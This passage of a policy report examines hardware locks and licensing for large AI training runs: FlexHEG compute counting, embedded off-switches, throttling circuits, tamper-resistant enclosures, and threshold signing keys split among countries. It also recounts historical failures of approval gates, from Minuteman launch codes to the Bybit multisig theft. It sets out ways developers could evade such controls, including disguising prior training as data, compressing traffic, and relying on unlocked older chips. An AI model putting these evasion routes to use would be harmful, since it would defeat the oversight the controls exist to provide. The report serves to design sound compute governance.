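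The other mechanism counts the computation behind each result. A guarantee processor keeps a list of every chip that could have contributed to the data it holds, with a FLOP total for each. It sends the list along with the data, and the receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the highest total reported for each chip.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. Chip B reports 3,000 operations. If chip A added that number to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. Keeping separate totals for A and B avoids the double counting. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list of such totals for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely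 exchange.

This count can separate a large training run from customer service, which a chip-hour budget could not do. Suppose a company answers questions with independent groups of 72 chips. If each chip works at 40% of its top speed, as in the example run, a group would reach about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, less than 1% of 10^26. The groups exchange nothing, so their totals would never merge. In the example run, the totals merge because all 100,000 chips contribute to one model. A gate could let each small group run without a signature and require one before any total passed the threshold.

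A developer could try to hide earlier training by taking a partly trained model out of the system and bringing it back as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could check data from outside, or that the chips could refuse any large file until it was several months old. In their example, with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, someone who chained runs together to reach 10^27 FLOP would need at least 30 months. Small amounts of text from customers could still enter immediately, but the processors would have to record how much arrived.

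Encryption would use some of the chips' capacity. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated how much for the H100, and the table applies their estimate to the example run at $2 per chip-hour.

| Traffic that the chip encrypts | Share of computing | Cost for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to the wider network | 0.5% | $0.7 million |
| Data on the fast links between neighbouring chips | 3% | $4 million |
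| Data moving to and from the chip's own memory | 11% | $15 million |

Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these costs. The authors guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate a 1% to 2% increase in total costs, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the scheme.

The guarantee processor also has to check that the chip did the work it reported. Petrie and Aarne propose that it repeat random pieces of the work. A processor with about 1/192 of the power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip could keep up with one of that chip's 192 main computing units. It would therefore miss many falsely reported operations, but it would probably catch a developer who falsified thousands of them.

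Nobody had built a complete FlexHEG system when Petrie and Aarne wrote, though a prototype could measure a chip's power use. They propose a development programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. Its early goals would be a case that reveals tampering, an open design for the guarantee processor, and software that checks the work. If the parts fitted easily into current data centres, the system could be ready in two to four years.

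The first place to add a check would be the network card, which connects a group of chips to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already uses its own cards with Nvidia's equipment, so a data centre could in principle add the check there without a new AI chip. The check would miss traffic that stayed inside a rack. That is acceptable for a gate on very large runs, because a single rack of 72 of the example's chips would take about 110 years to finish the example run.

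### Thousands of small locks

A guarantee processor gives an attacker one main target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a 2025 paper by Petrie, instead proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the AI chip. Each would do a minor but necessary job, such as routing data, and would stop doing it without a current licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the computing circuits around them.

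Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers up. The block then produces a random number, which the owner passes to the regulator, and accepts only a licence signed for that number. It checks the licence with a public key built into its circuits, so it holds no secret to extract. Petrie would also include blocks of other designs, some without random numbers and some without any cryptography, so that a flaw in one method would not unlock the whole chip.

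A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. This is a design on paper, and a chip maker would have to build it into a new chip. Petrie acknowledges that placing thousands of blocks could complicate the layout and that a faulty block could stop a legitimate owner's work.

The example run would need 5.8 billion licences if, as one of Petrie's calculations assumes, each chip had 1,000 blocks and each block needed two licences a day. A person could approve the run once, but software would have to issue the licences, and the chips could not verify that the software was following that person's decision. Each chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each renewal. Petrie expects some owners to worry that these messages could carry secrets out of data centres that are isolated from the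 internet.

Like the 2024 firmware, these blocks would control use of the whole chip. Petrie leaves approval of particular jobs or models to future work. The blocks would make a licence much harder to evade, but a regulator who wanted to approve one training run and refuse another would still need something like the FlexHEG count.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Stopping a chip also stops any harmless work it is doing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits that would slow AI programs by restricting the chip's access to its memory. AI programs constantly move large amounts of data, so these limits slow them more than they slow many other programs.

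The researchers chose four limits. Three apply to the cache, a store of fast memory that the whole chip shares. One reduces how much of the cache the chip can use, another delays each reply from it, and the third makes replies less frequent. The fourth limit restricts how many sections of its own memory a computing unit can reach at once.

They tested the limits on a simulated A100 running the calculations that language models use to answer questions. Cutting the available cache to one-eighth slowed the reading of a question by 80% but the writing of the answer by only 3%. Making the wait for the cache eight times as long slowed writing by 80% and reading by 3%. A chip would need at least two of the limits to slow both stages. The three cache limits had much less effect on six non-AI programs, but the fourth limit also slowed one physics simulation considerably.

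Each limit would need no more than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that store a single bit, which is negligible on a modern chip. The slowest took full effect within 80,000 cycles, which is less than 60 microseconds on an A100. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a slip.)

Ma and colleagues did not simulate training. The limits would probably slow it too, because it uses similar calculations, but how much is uncertain. If training also slowed by 80%, the example run would take about 145 days instead of 29. A regulator would have nearly four more months to investigate, but the run would still finish. A developer with 500,000 slowed chips could finish in the original 29 days if it could keep that many working together efficiently.

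The circuits also need a trigger. Ma and colleagues leave this to other researchers, but suggest either a detector on the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority. An owner could block the message. Combining the circuits with an expiring licence would avoid this problem, because the chip could slow itself down when the licence expired. A hospital whose renewal arrived late would then have a slow system for a few hours instead of no system. The slowdown would affect the hospital's language model as much as a developer's training run, because the limits distinguish AI work from other work but don't distinguish training a model from using one.

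### Chips that are bad at training

Under the October 2026 proposal, manufacturers would make only chips that run existing models, for perhaps ten years. A regulator would not need to recognize training if most chips could not do it on a useful scale.

Engineers could make training impractical by limiting how much data each group of chips can send to other groups. Suppose many groups each hold a copy of a one-terabyte model and exchange corrections of the same size after every training step. If each group could send only one gigabyte a second, every exchange would take about 17 minutes, and a run of 10,000 steps would spend nearly four months on exchanges. A group writing 10,000 words a second for customers would send less than a tenth of a megabyte a second, so the limit would not affect it.

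Developers can reduce the traffic by exchanging corrections less often or compressing them, and Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to improve. A limit in hardware would gradually become less effective, and nobody could tighten it on chips already sold. Developers could also get around it in reinforcement learning by using the new chips for the long stage in which a model attempts tasks and reserving their older training chips for the updates.

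In early 2026 US officials discussed a related control, a draft rule under which even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed an export licence. To qualify for an exemption, the buyer would have had to accept software that prevented the chips from joining a larger cluster, according to The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. A thousand of the example's chips would need nearly eight years to complete the example run, so the size limit was strict enough to prevent very large runs, but the rule would have relied on software at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department soon withdrew the draft, and an official said it had never progressed beyond an early stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

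FlexHEG chips could apply a similar limit to unlicensed use only. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a "baseline ruleset" that would remain available if a licence expired. Small clusters with slow outside connections could always operate, and larger ones could run models that authorities had signed as safe. Most owners who only used their chips to answer questions with existing models might then never need a licence, and developers would apply for one to train something large.

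This would remove much of a licensing office's power over hospitals and banks, and that power is one of the main political objections to locks. But the permission would be permanent, even if a model that an authority had signed as safe turned out to be dangerous. If researchers later found a loophole in the baseline rules, the regulator could not force owners to install a correction.

### How much tampering a lock has to survive

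All of these designs rely on hardware that the owner cannot easily alter. In a report based on an August 2024 workshop of security, AI and policy researchers, O'Gara and colleagues call strong protection against tampering essential and list it among the problems that need more research.

Firmware locks are the weakest against a skilled owner. Someone with access to the circuit board can sometimes disturb a chip during startup so that it accepts firmware it should reject. Manufacturers can add defences, such as repeating the firmware check and comparing the results, but a firmware update cannot add every defence to existing chips.

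An enclosure can make tampering visible or respond to it. A visible seal is enough when inspectors visit regularly and the regulator can act on what they find. An approval gate needs an enclosure that responds, because the owner may no longer care about getting caught. Sensors in its walls would have to detect an intrusion and disable the chip before the owner could remove the lock. Petrie and Aarne suggest disabling the chip with a burst of excessive voltage or a set of permanent internal fuses. American nuclear weapons with active protection systems work on the same principle.

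A warhead is easier to seal than an AI chip. It spends most of its time in storage, while some AI chips produce up to 1,200 watts of heat that has to escape through the enclosure. Chips also fail, and technicians need to replace them. An enclosure for a single chip would have to fit closely around each model. One for a whole rack would be easier to design, but a technician might have to break the seal to repair a single part, and a successful intruder would gain many chips at once.

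Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under the US government's standard for tamper-resistant security modules. These devices protect cryptographic processors, not AI chips. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers have broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device.

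The cost of attacking each chip matters because a large run needs so many. The example run uses about $139 million of chip time. An attack that cost $1,000 per chip would add $100 million, which a determined developer might pay. At $10,000 per chip, the attack would cost $1 billion, the entire budget of the secret project that Petrie wanted his embedded blocks to withstand. Labour could also be an obstacle. If each chip took an hour of skilled work, 100 technicians would need about six months to unlock the cluster, and any of them could report it.

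### Chips already in use

Hardware locks would not affect chips already sold. Petrie's firmware update could be installed on some of them, but any chip without it would keep running as before. He suggests that governments require the update where they can. Elsewhere, chip makers could make it a condition of warranties, and the US government could make it a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases. These incentives would have little effect on smugglers, who have no warranty and do not apply for approval.

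New chips would take years to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding integrated FlexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. Citing the research institute Epoch AI, they add another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older generation stops being useful for the most advanced training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer begins serious work. If Nvidia began in January 2027, the old chips would reach that point between late 2030 and late 2034. They had wanted FlexHEG systems in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

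Epoch AI also estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every ten months. The table shows how quickly unlocked chips would become a small share of that total if the growth continued, every new chip had a lock from a certain day on, and all the old chips kept working. It also shows how long 100,000 unlocked chips would need to match the example run's result if training methods improved threefold each year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites.

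| Years after locks begin | Unlocked share of computing power | Time to match the example run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 29 days |
| 1 | 44% | 10 days |
| 2 | 19% | 3 days |
| 3 | 8% | 26 hours |
| 4 | 4% | 9 hours |

A lock on new chips alone would become steadily more useful against models that are dangerous because they are far ahead of all others, since the older, unlocked chips would fall behind. It would do less to stop models from reaching a fixed dangerous ability, because training a model to that level on the old chips gets easier every year. That risk would remain until the old chips wore out.

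Inspectors would have to cover the gap with records of where the older chips are and what they are doing. Those records would be weakest for the oldest equipment, since Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software cannot use attestation on the H100.

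## Who would hold the signing keys

Whoever can sign a valid approval controls every chip that checks for one. The choice of key holder matters more when the lock is harder to break, because an owner who disagrees with a decision can no longer get around it by changing the software. The main candidates are the developer's own officers, the chip maker, a national regulator and a group of states.

### The developer, the chip maker and the regulator

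A developer's own officers know the project and can approve a run without revealing trade secrets outside the company. Their keys would restrain employees and AI agents, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's leadership. Requiring three officers to sign instead of one changes little if the same chief executive can dismiss all three.

If Nvidia, as the chip maker, held the key, a developer could not approve its own runs. But Nvidia would have to refuse some of its largest customers, and foreign buyers would have little reason to see an American company's key as independent of the US government.

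A chip maker can also hold a kind of master key even when someone else issues the licences. If six countries controlled the licences but Nvidia alone signed the chips' firmware, Nvidia could release a version without the licence check, and a government with power over Nvidia could order it to. A multilateral system therefore also has to share control of firmware updates. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests requiring certain key states, or a large majority of the members, to sign any change to the chips' rules.

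A national regulator can refuse a company without worrying about lost sales, and courts and elected politicians can overrule it. Giving it the keys protects the public from a reckless developer, but the chips' owners have to trust the regulator's government and its successors for as long as the chips last. The bill that Foster described to Reuters in 2025 would have directed American regulators to write the rules for stopping unlicensed chips from starting, but Foster does not want the power to stay in one country. He says scientists he knows who have worked in Europe, Asia and the United States distrust the American government to a degree he would never have believed.

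### Splitting a key among six countries

Foster would give a key to each of six countries that control essential steps in making advanced chips, and any four of them could issue a licence. No single government could issue or block a licence, and the system would still work if it lost any two members. He has not settled on the six, but he cites Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and Korean device research as examples of what these countries contribute, and Taiwan as an example of a holder that a war might remove.

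In the simplest version, which needs no new mathematics, each country has its own secret key. The chip stores all six public keys and runs when it has four valid signatures on the same licence. Anyone can see which countries signed, but every chip needs a new list of public keys whenever the membership changes.

Foster instead describes splitting one key and reassembling it. The standard method hides the key in the equation of a curve. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A straight line starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step, and the holders receive its heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can trace it back to 7. One holder alone cannot, because many lines pass through a single point. A four-of-six scheme uses a more complicated curve that takes four points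 to determine.

Reassembling the key is a serious weakness, because the computer that does it then holds the whole key and could keep a copy. After the first licence, the protection would depend on that one computer.

A threshold signature lets the holders sign without ever reconstructing the key. Each holder uses its share to make a partial signature, and software combines the partial signatures into a full one. Suppose the key is 7, the two holders' shares are 10 and 13, and signing means multiplying a message's fingerprint by the key. If the fingerprint is 5, the full signature is 35. The first holder multiplies 5 by 10 to get 50, and the second multiplies 5 by 13 to get 65. Doubling the first result and subtracting the second gives 35, without anyone computing the key. In this toy version anyone could find the key by dividing 35 by 5, so real schemes use a form of multiplication that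 nobody can feasibly reverse.

The chip checks one ordinary signature against one public key. The countries can divide the key again among a new set of members without changing any chips, but four former holders who secretly kept their old shares could still sign together. The signature doesn't show which four countries took part, so the group would need its own record of who approved each licence.

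### Misuse and availability

Suppose each key holder has a 5% chance of being corrupted, so that it would sign a licence it should refuse, and a separate 5% chance of being unavailable when a request arrives. Suppose also that one holder's problems do not make another's more likely. Four of the six have to be corrupted before the group issues a false licence. There are 15 ways to pick exactly four holders from six, 6 ways to pick five and one way to pick all six:

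15 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95² + 6 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95 + 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.000086, or about 0.009%

The same method gives the chance that at least four holders are available. The last column of the table shows the chance that fewer than four are available, expressed as days per year.

| Signatures needed | Chance of a false licence | Availability | Days a year without enough signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 95% | 18 |
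| Both of two | 0.25% | 90.3% | 36 |
| Any one of six | 26% | almost 100% | almost none |
| Any four of six | 0.009% | 99.8% | 0.8 |
| Any five of six | 0.0002% | 96.7% | 12 |
| All six | almost none | 73.5% | 97 |

Requiring four of six signatures makes both misuse and being unable to issue a licence much less likely than with a single key. Requiring all six would make misuse even rarer, but the group would be unable to issue a licence on about one day in four. With seven-day licences, that would stop a lot of legitimate work.

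*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also mentions a system in which a licence from any one of several governments is enough. This protects owners from an unfair refusal, because they can ask another government. But a developer with a dangerous project can do the same, so a false licence is five times as likely as with a single key.

A corrupted holder may also refuse valid requests, perhaps to hold back a foreign competitor. Under a four-of-six rule, three refusals block a licence. If corrupted holders always refused, the group could issue a valid licence 98.5% of the time, compared with 54% if all six had to sign. The threshold also limits the effect of honest mistakes. In the earlier example, six reviewers who each had a veto wrongly blocked about 11% of safe runs. Under a four-of-six rule, they would block about 0.015%.

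### When holders fail together

These figures depend on the holders failing independently, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Suppose each country still has a 5% chance of being corrupted, but a fifth of that risk comes from something that affects all six at once, such as a flaw in shared signing software. The chance of a false licence rises from 0.009% to about 1%. Requiring all six signatures would barely reduce that chance, because the shared flaw would give an attacker all six.

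If six governments hold signing keys but all read the same safety documents from the same developer, they will tend to miss the same danger. An independent review by each country would help, but the developer would have to show its secrets to more people.

Political ties could also make the holders less independent. Foster's countries are mostly American allies, and several rely on the United States for their defence. If three of them always followed Washington's lead, the United States could issue any licence it wanted, even if the other two objected. A group of countries chosen because they are on good terms is therefore likely to have fewer independent members than keys.

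Availability has a similar problem. Suppose the six holders were the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A war in East Asia could put the last three out of contact, leaving three when the chips need four signatures. Foster's plan protects against losing Taiwan alone, but an attack on Taiwan might also affect its neighbours.

The countries could reduce these risks by using different software and equipment, storing their keys in different regions and admitting members that do not depend on one another. The last step would be the hardest, because independent governments are more likely to disagree.

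### Nuclear weapons on allied soil

Permissive action links (PALs) are a better precedent for control by one government than for shared control. The United States kept the codes for its weapons in Europe. An ally whose pilots were assigned to deliver American bombs could refuse to fly them, but it had no code or key that would stop American crews from using the American weapons on its territory.

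Britain tried for years to get a firmer say. The National Security Archive (2005) recounts that in December 1950 President Truman promised Prime Minister Clement Attlee that he would consult Britain before using the bomb unless the United States was under attack, but refused to put the promise in writing. In 1952 the two governments agreed that using British bases in an emergency would be a joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", wording that gave Washington a way out. In 1958 President Eisenhower accepted more detailed consultation procedures but not a veto. His administration also worried that other NATO members would ask for a veto if they learned of Britain's arrangement.

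The Thor missiles in Britain were an exception. Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* explains that domestic political pressure made Britain unwilling to accept American crews, while the US McMahon Act required the warheads to stay under American control. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, trace the missiles' dual-key system, which gave each government a veto, to an agreement of February 1958. Orders reached the squadrons through separate British and American channels, so one forged order would not have been enough to launch a missile. During the negotiations, British officials asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over certain missiles.

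The two vetoes were not equally strong. The original plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles, but getting the missiles ready would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the government decided to keep the warheads attached. According to an American memorandum, the "only real control" left to the United States would be one of the firing keys.

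The same year, a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force began correcting the fault in all the missiles. Another British launch officer recalled that inventing ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than exploit them. Twigge and Scott think British crews might have been able to arm the missiles on their own, since Thor never had PALs. They consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch.

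A veto over training would have the same weakness if one partner ran the data centre, because its staff could examine the lock every day while the foreign government held only a key. The foreign government would need inspectors at the site, or an enclosure that disabled the chips if anyone tampered with it.

Thor is therefore a precedent for two allies sharing control with a veto each. Foster's rule would instead let four governments overrule the other two, and neither Thor nor the PALs offer a precedent for that. The United States, which refused Britain even a veto over American bombers on British bases, would have to accept that other countries could license a training run it opposed.

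Foster's plan would also leave out China, since one of its purposes is to keep advanced chips away from China, Russia and Iran. A system meant to reassure rivals would have to include them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests requiring several states to approve large training runs if milder measures do not ease their rivalry. Each side could hold three keys, with two signatures required from each. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of a false licence would be about 0.005%, and enough signers would be available 98.6% of the time. Even with enough signers available, either side could refuse every run that might help the other.

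### A holder who says no

A licensing authority could favour its own country's companies and describe each refusal of a foreign rival as a safety decision. General rules built into the chips are harder to abuse because they apply to every owner, while a signer can refuse one owner and approve another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that authorities be able to prove how they have used this power. An authority can prove that it issued a licence by showing it, but proving that it did not secretly issue one is much harder. The chips could help by accepting only licences that appear in a public log.

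A government can also change its licensing policy. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes a proposed AI OVERWATCH Act that would cancel existing export licences, refuse new ones until the administration submitted a new national security strategy, and give Congress 30 days to review later approvals. Chips that customers already have would keep working under export licensing, but a similar blanket refusal of operating licences would stop them as each licence ran out. Under a four-of-six rule, the other members could keep issuing licences after one government withdrew, as long as that government did not also control the firmware.

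### What American law would require

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how American courts might treat rules that require government approval before a company trains or releases an AI model. They find that no agency can impose such rules now, so Congress would have to grant the authority. They also expect disputes about due process, the constitutional requirement that the government follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told courts to weigh what the person stands to lose, how much the risk of a mistake would fall with better procedures, and the burden those procedures would place on the government.

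A regulator probably has a stronger legal position before training than after it. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find that a developer has a protected interest in a model that does not yet exist, though money already spent preparing for the run might support a claim. They advise Congress to state exactly when a developer's entitlement begins.

Taking away an existing licence is harder. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. Mark and Scher think a court could similarly require a hearing before a regulator ended an AI company's licence. The main exception is an emergency, since courts have allowed officials to seize diseased food and hear from the owner afterwards. According to CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act banned features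 that disable a chip without due process, and cases like these would help to define due process.

Mark and Scher suggest licences that lapse unless the regulator renews them, because a permanent licence would create a permanent entitlement. They cite *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university did not renew it. The case seems to favour expiring licences that chips could check. However, under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force if its holder has applied for renewal on time and the agency has not yet decided. A chip would still stop on the expiry date, so unless Congress changed the rule, the regulator would have to sign a temporary licence for everyone whose application was pending. It could not legally block an existing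 owner just by being slow.

A developer that suspected favouritism could cite *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). In that case, a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one owner before connecting her to the water supply, but asked others for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court held that even a single person can object to being treated differently for no rational reason. Mark and Scher expect such challenges to AI licensing decisions to fail in most cases, and they advise regulators to keep evidence of each company's violations. Courts would probably catch crude favouritism but let stand a refusal backed by a plausible safety concern.

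Free speech law could impose stricter conditions. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its trained parameters, though the question is unsettled. If courts did apply the First Amendment, an approval system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The burden of proof would then fall on the government, not on the developer as supporters of a gate want.

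Ordinary administrative procedure could also delay changes to the system. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher estimate that this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268 days. The regulator might have to repeat the process whenever new training methods required new questions. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from several such procedures.

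These protections apply to decisions by the American government. If Germany, Japan and the Netherlands blocked a licence under Foster's plan, an American developer could not expect a court in Washington to order them to sign. A data centre owner in Indonesia would be in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. The member countries could set up a joint appeals court, but if that court could make the chips accept a licence the members had refused, its judges would in effect hold a key too.

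## How approval gates have been evaded

The approval gate failures that official inquiries have documented are often more ordinary than the theft of a key. In some cases, people who worked with a control every day stopped applying it properly because it slowed them down, while their superiors still believed it worked. In others, the control worked as intended, but people moved the activity to a place where it did not apply.

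### A launch code that every crew knew

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004), a former Minuteman launch officer, writes that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, set the codes for their locks to eight zeros so that the locks could not delay a wartime launch. In the early 1970s, his crew's checklist required them to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. Blair also recounts asking Robert McNamara in January 2004 about the locks on the missiles in the 1960s. McNamara replied that he had personally made sure the Air Force installed them. When Blair told him that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

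Ten years later the Air Force denied the story to Congress. Blair (2015) quotes the denial, "A code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile, and disputes it using the Air Force's own documents. According to the 1973 technical manual, the code switches would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist included turning the switch that unlocked the missiles, but no earlier step for entering a code. The 1978 edition added that step, and the normal setting of the switches also changed.

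The best evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which its historians wrote decades before the argument over the locks. It says the command had to remove the unlocking code from each launch centre to end the centre's "independent launch capability", after which the code would arrive only with a launch order. So until 1977 the crews had the code, and the lock could not stop them. Whether the code was eight zeros matters much less, and the evidence for that is the manual, the missing step and Blair's memory. Throughout, several officers still had to turn keys together to launch.

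The two accounts suggest different reasons for the change. Blair's 2004 article describes his campaign to make the Air Force take the threat of terrorists in a launch centre seriously, and notes that the Air Force activated the locks in 1977, the year he co-wrote an article on the subject. According to the official history, the command wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift and needed equipment to prevent an unauthorized launch while that officer slept. Blair says the command was trying to save money by employing fewer crews, and that officers had already been sleeping on duty, in breach of the two-person rule.

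A gate on training could become useless in the same way. A developer in a hurry could leave a signing key on the cluster and let software sign every request, or an overworked regulator could issue one approval that covered everything. The chips would still require signatures and receive them, so an official who checked only that the lock existed would wrongly conclude, as McNamara did, that it was working. A better test would be to submit a large job without a valid approval and see whether it starts.

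Approval records could also expose approvals that nobody reviewed, since no person reads a request in one second at 4 a.m. every day. But access to the records is not enough, because someone has to read them and know what the rule was for. The Minuteman manual that gave the code setting as eight zeros was unclassified.

### Four checks that nobody made

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without the crew knowing they were on board. Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), said that nobody missed the warheads for more than 36 hours.

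The Air Force was moving old cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. Each B-52 carried six under each wing, on a rack called a pylon. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that staff at Minot decided to replace one of the two scheduled pylons with another, whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents, so the crews collected the original pylon, whose missiles still contained warheads.

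A cruise missile looks the same from the outside with or without a warhead, so the procedure required four groups to check what was inside: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. None of them did it properly. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work under way, but crews habitually attached the trailer at the same time. Some of the crews the board later interviewed did not think that "verify" meant physically looking. Placards and orange cones had once marked missiles without warheads, but by 2007 the marking at Minot was a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon.

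The four checks were not independent, because every group already believed the missiles were empty and could assume that an earlier group had looked. Four people who sign for a training run could fail in the same way if each assumes that the other three have read the request.

A scheduler or chip that checks signatures would do one part of the job better than the crews, because it compares the program's fingerprint with the approved one every time, however sure everyone is that they match. When the plan and the work documents disagreed, such a check would have rejected the load if it had used the plan. People would still have to judge the danger of a run, but they could at least write down their own assessments before seeing anyone else's.

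The crews went to the wrong pylon because they had the wrong document, but the Air Force had also stopped using a record that might have prevented the accident. Crews had once confirmed serial numbers and signed a formal document each time a bomber's weapons changed hands. The service still required this for the warheads of long-range missiles, which travel off the base, but had dropped it for bomber weapons, which moved only on the base for exercises. The board recommended bringing it back. A crew at Barksdale eventually found the warheads by following the normal procedure.

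The Air Force then counted every nuclear weapon in its custody, removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily withdrew 90 people's certification for nuclear work. Three inquiries produced 132 recommendations, and by the February 2008 hearing the service had completed nearly a quarter of them. Its own investigation blamed a small group of airmen but also found a long decline in discipline, and Senator John Warner pointed out that these findings were hard to reconcile. The board supported the second explanation, reporting that the Department of Defense had received credible warnings for at least a decade and that inspectors had failed to notice the shortcuts.

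A separate Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, appointed by the defense secretary in June 2008, linked the flight to a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan in 2006. About three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board reviewed the Air Force's progress. According to Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, the board found improvement but also some serious remaining problems, and it recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. That recommendation weighs against relying on more frequent inspections alone to keep an approval gate working.

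### Officers who cheated on their tests

Only people who know the task count toward the two-person rule, and the Air Force tests its launch officers to establish that they do. Harper (2014) reports in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* that Air Force investigators looking into suspected drug use in 2013 found test material on the phones of launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The resulting cheating inquiry implicated 100 officers, all lieutenants and captains. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up* adds that investigators could not substantiate the allegations against nine of them.

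Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* lists what the inquiry concluded about 79 officers.

| Conduct | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and did not get them | 3 |

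At a briefing on the inquiry, U.S. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that test scores had in some cases been the only basis for promotion. Even officers who knew the material well therefore had a reason to cheat, so the cheating does not prove incompetence. But it meant that the scores no longer showed which officers knew the material. A crew could have two certified people at the controls, as the rule required, without anyone knowing whether either would notice the other's mistake.

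The case also gives reason to doubt that insiders would report an unapproved training run. Dozens of people knew, but the inquiry began by accident, from evidence in an unrelated case. Those who knew were young officers whose careers depended on the results, and most had taken part themselves. Engineers with large shareholdings in a company racing to finish a model might behave similarly.

The base's commander resigned. DVIDS, a US military news service, reports that a general relieved nine other leaders, including the officer responsible for standards and evaluation. None of them had taken part in the cheating. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*, 79 officers and 10 leaders received some form of punishment. James also promised dramatic changes in how the service tested and trained its crews. The Bulletin of the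 Atomic Scientists (2015) reports that three studies from this period largely agreed, including one by a small team that looked only at training and evaluation.

People who sign for training runs would need some qualification too, and a certificate or a box marked "I have read this request" would be weak evidence of it. It would be better to mix false requests with planted faults into the real ones and count how many each signer catches. A signer who notices only half of the faults would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching ten in a row. The signers must not be able to warn one another which requests are false, or they could cheat, as officers did on the test at Malmstrom.

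### Valid signatures on the wrong request

In February 2025 thieves stole cryptocurrency from Bybit, then the second-largest exchange by trading volume. *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history* (McGrath, 2025) reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, confirmed a loss of $1.4 billion from an offline wallet, which is meant to be the safest place to keep such funds. The FBI (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion and blamed North Korea.

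Several people had to sign before money could leave Bybit's wallet, and they did. Bybit and the investigators it hired said the signers' screens showed a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. The transaction they signed actually gave the thieves control of the wallet. The false display came through software that all the signers used, supplied by an outside company, Safe.

The thieves did not need to steal the signers' keys. Every signature was genuine and came from the right person, so a machine that checked the signatures would accept the request. Requiring more signers would not have helped much either, because they all relied on the same software to see what they were approving.

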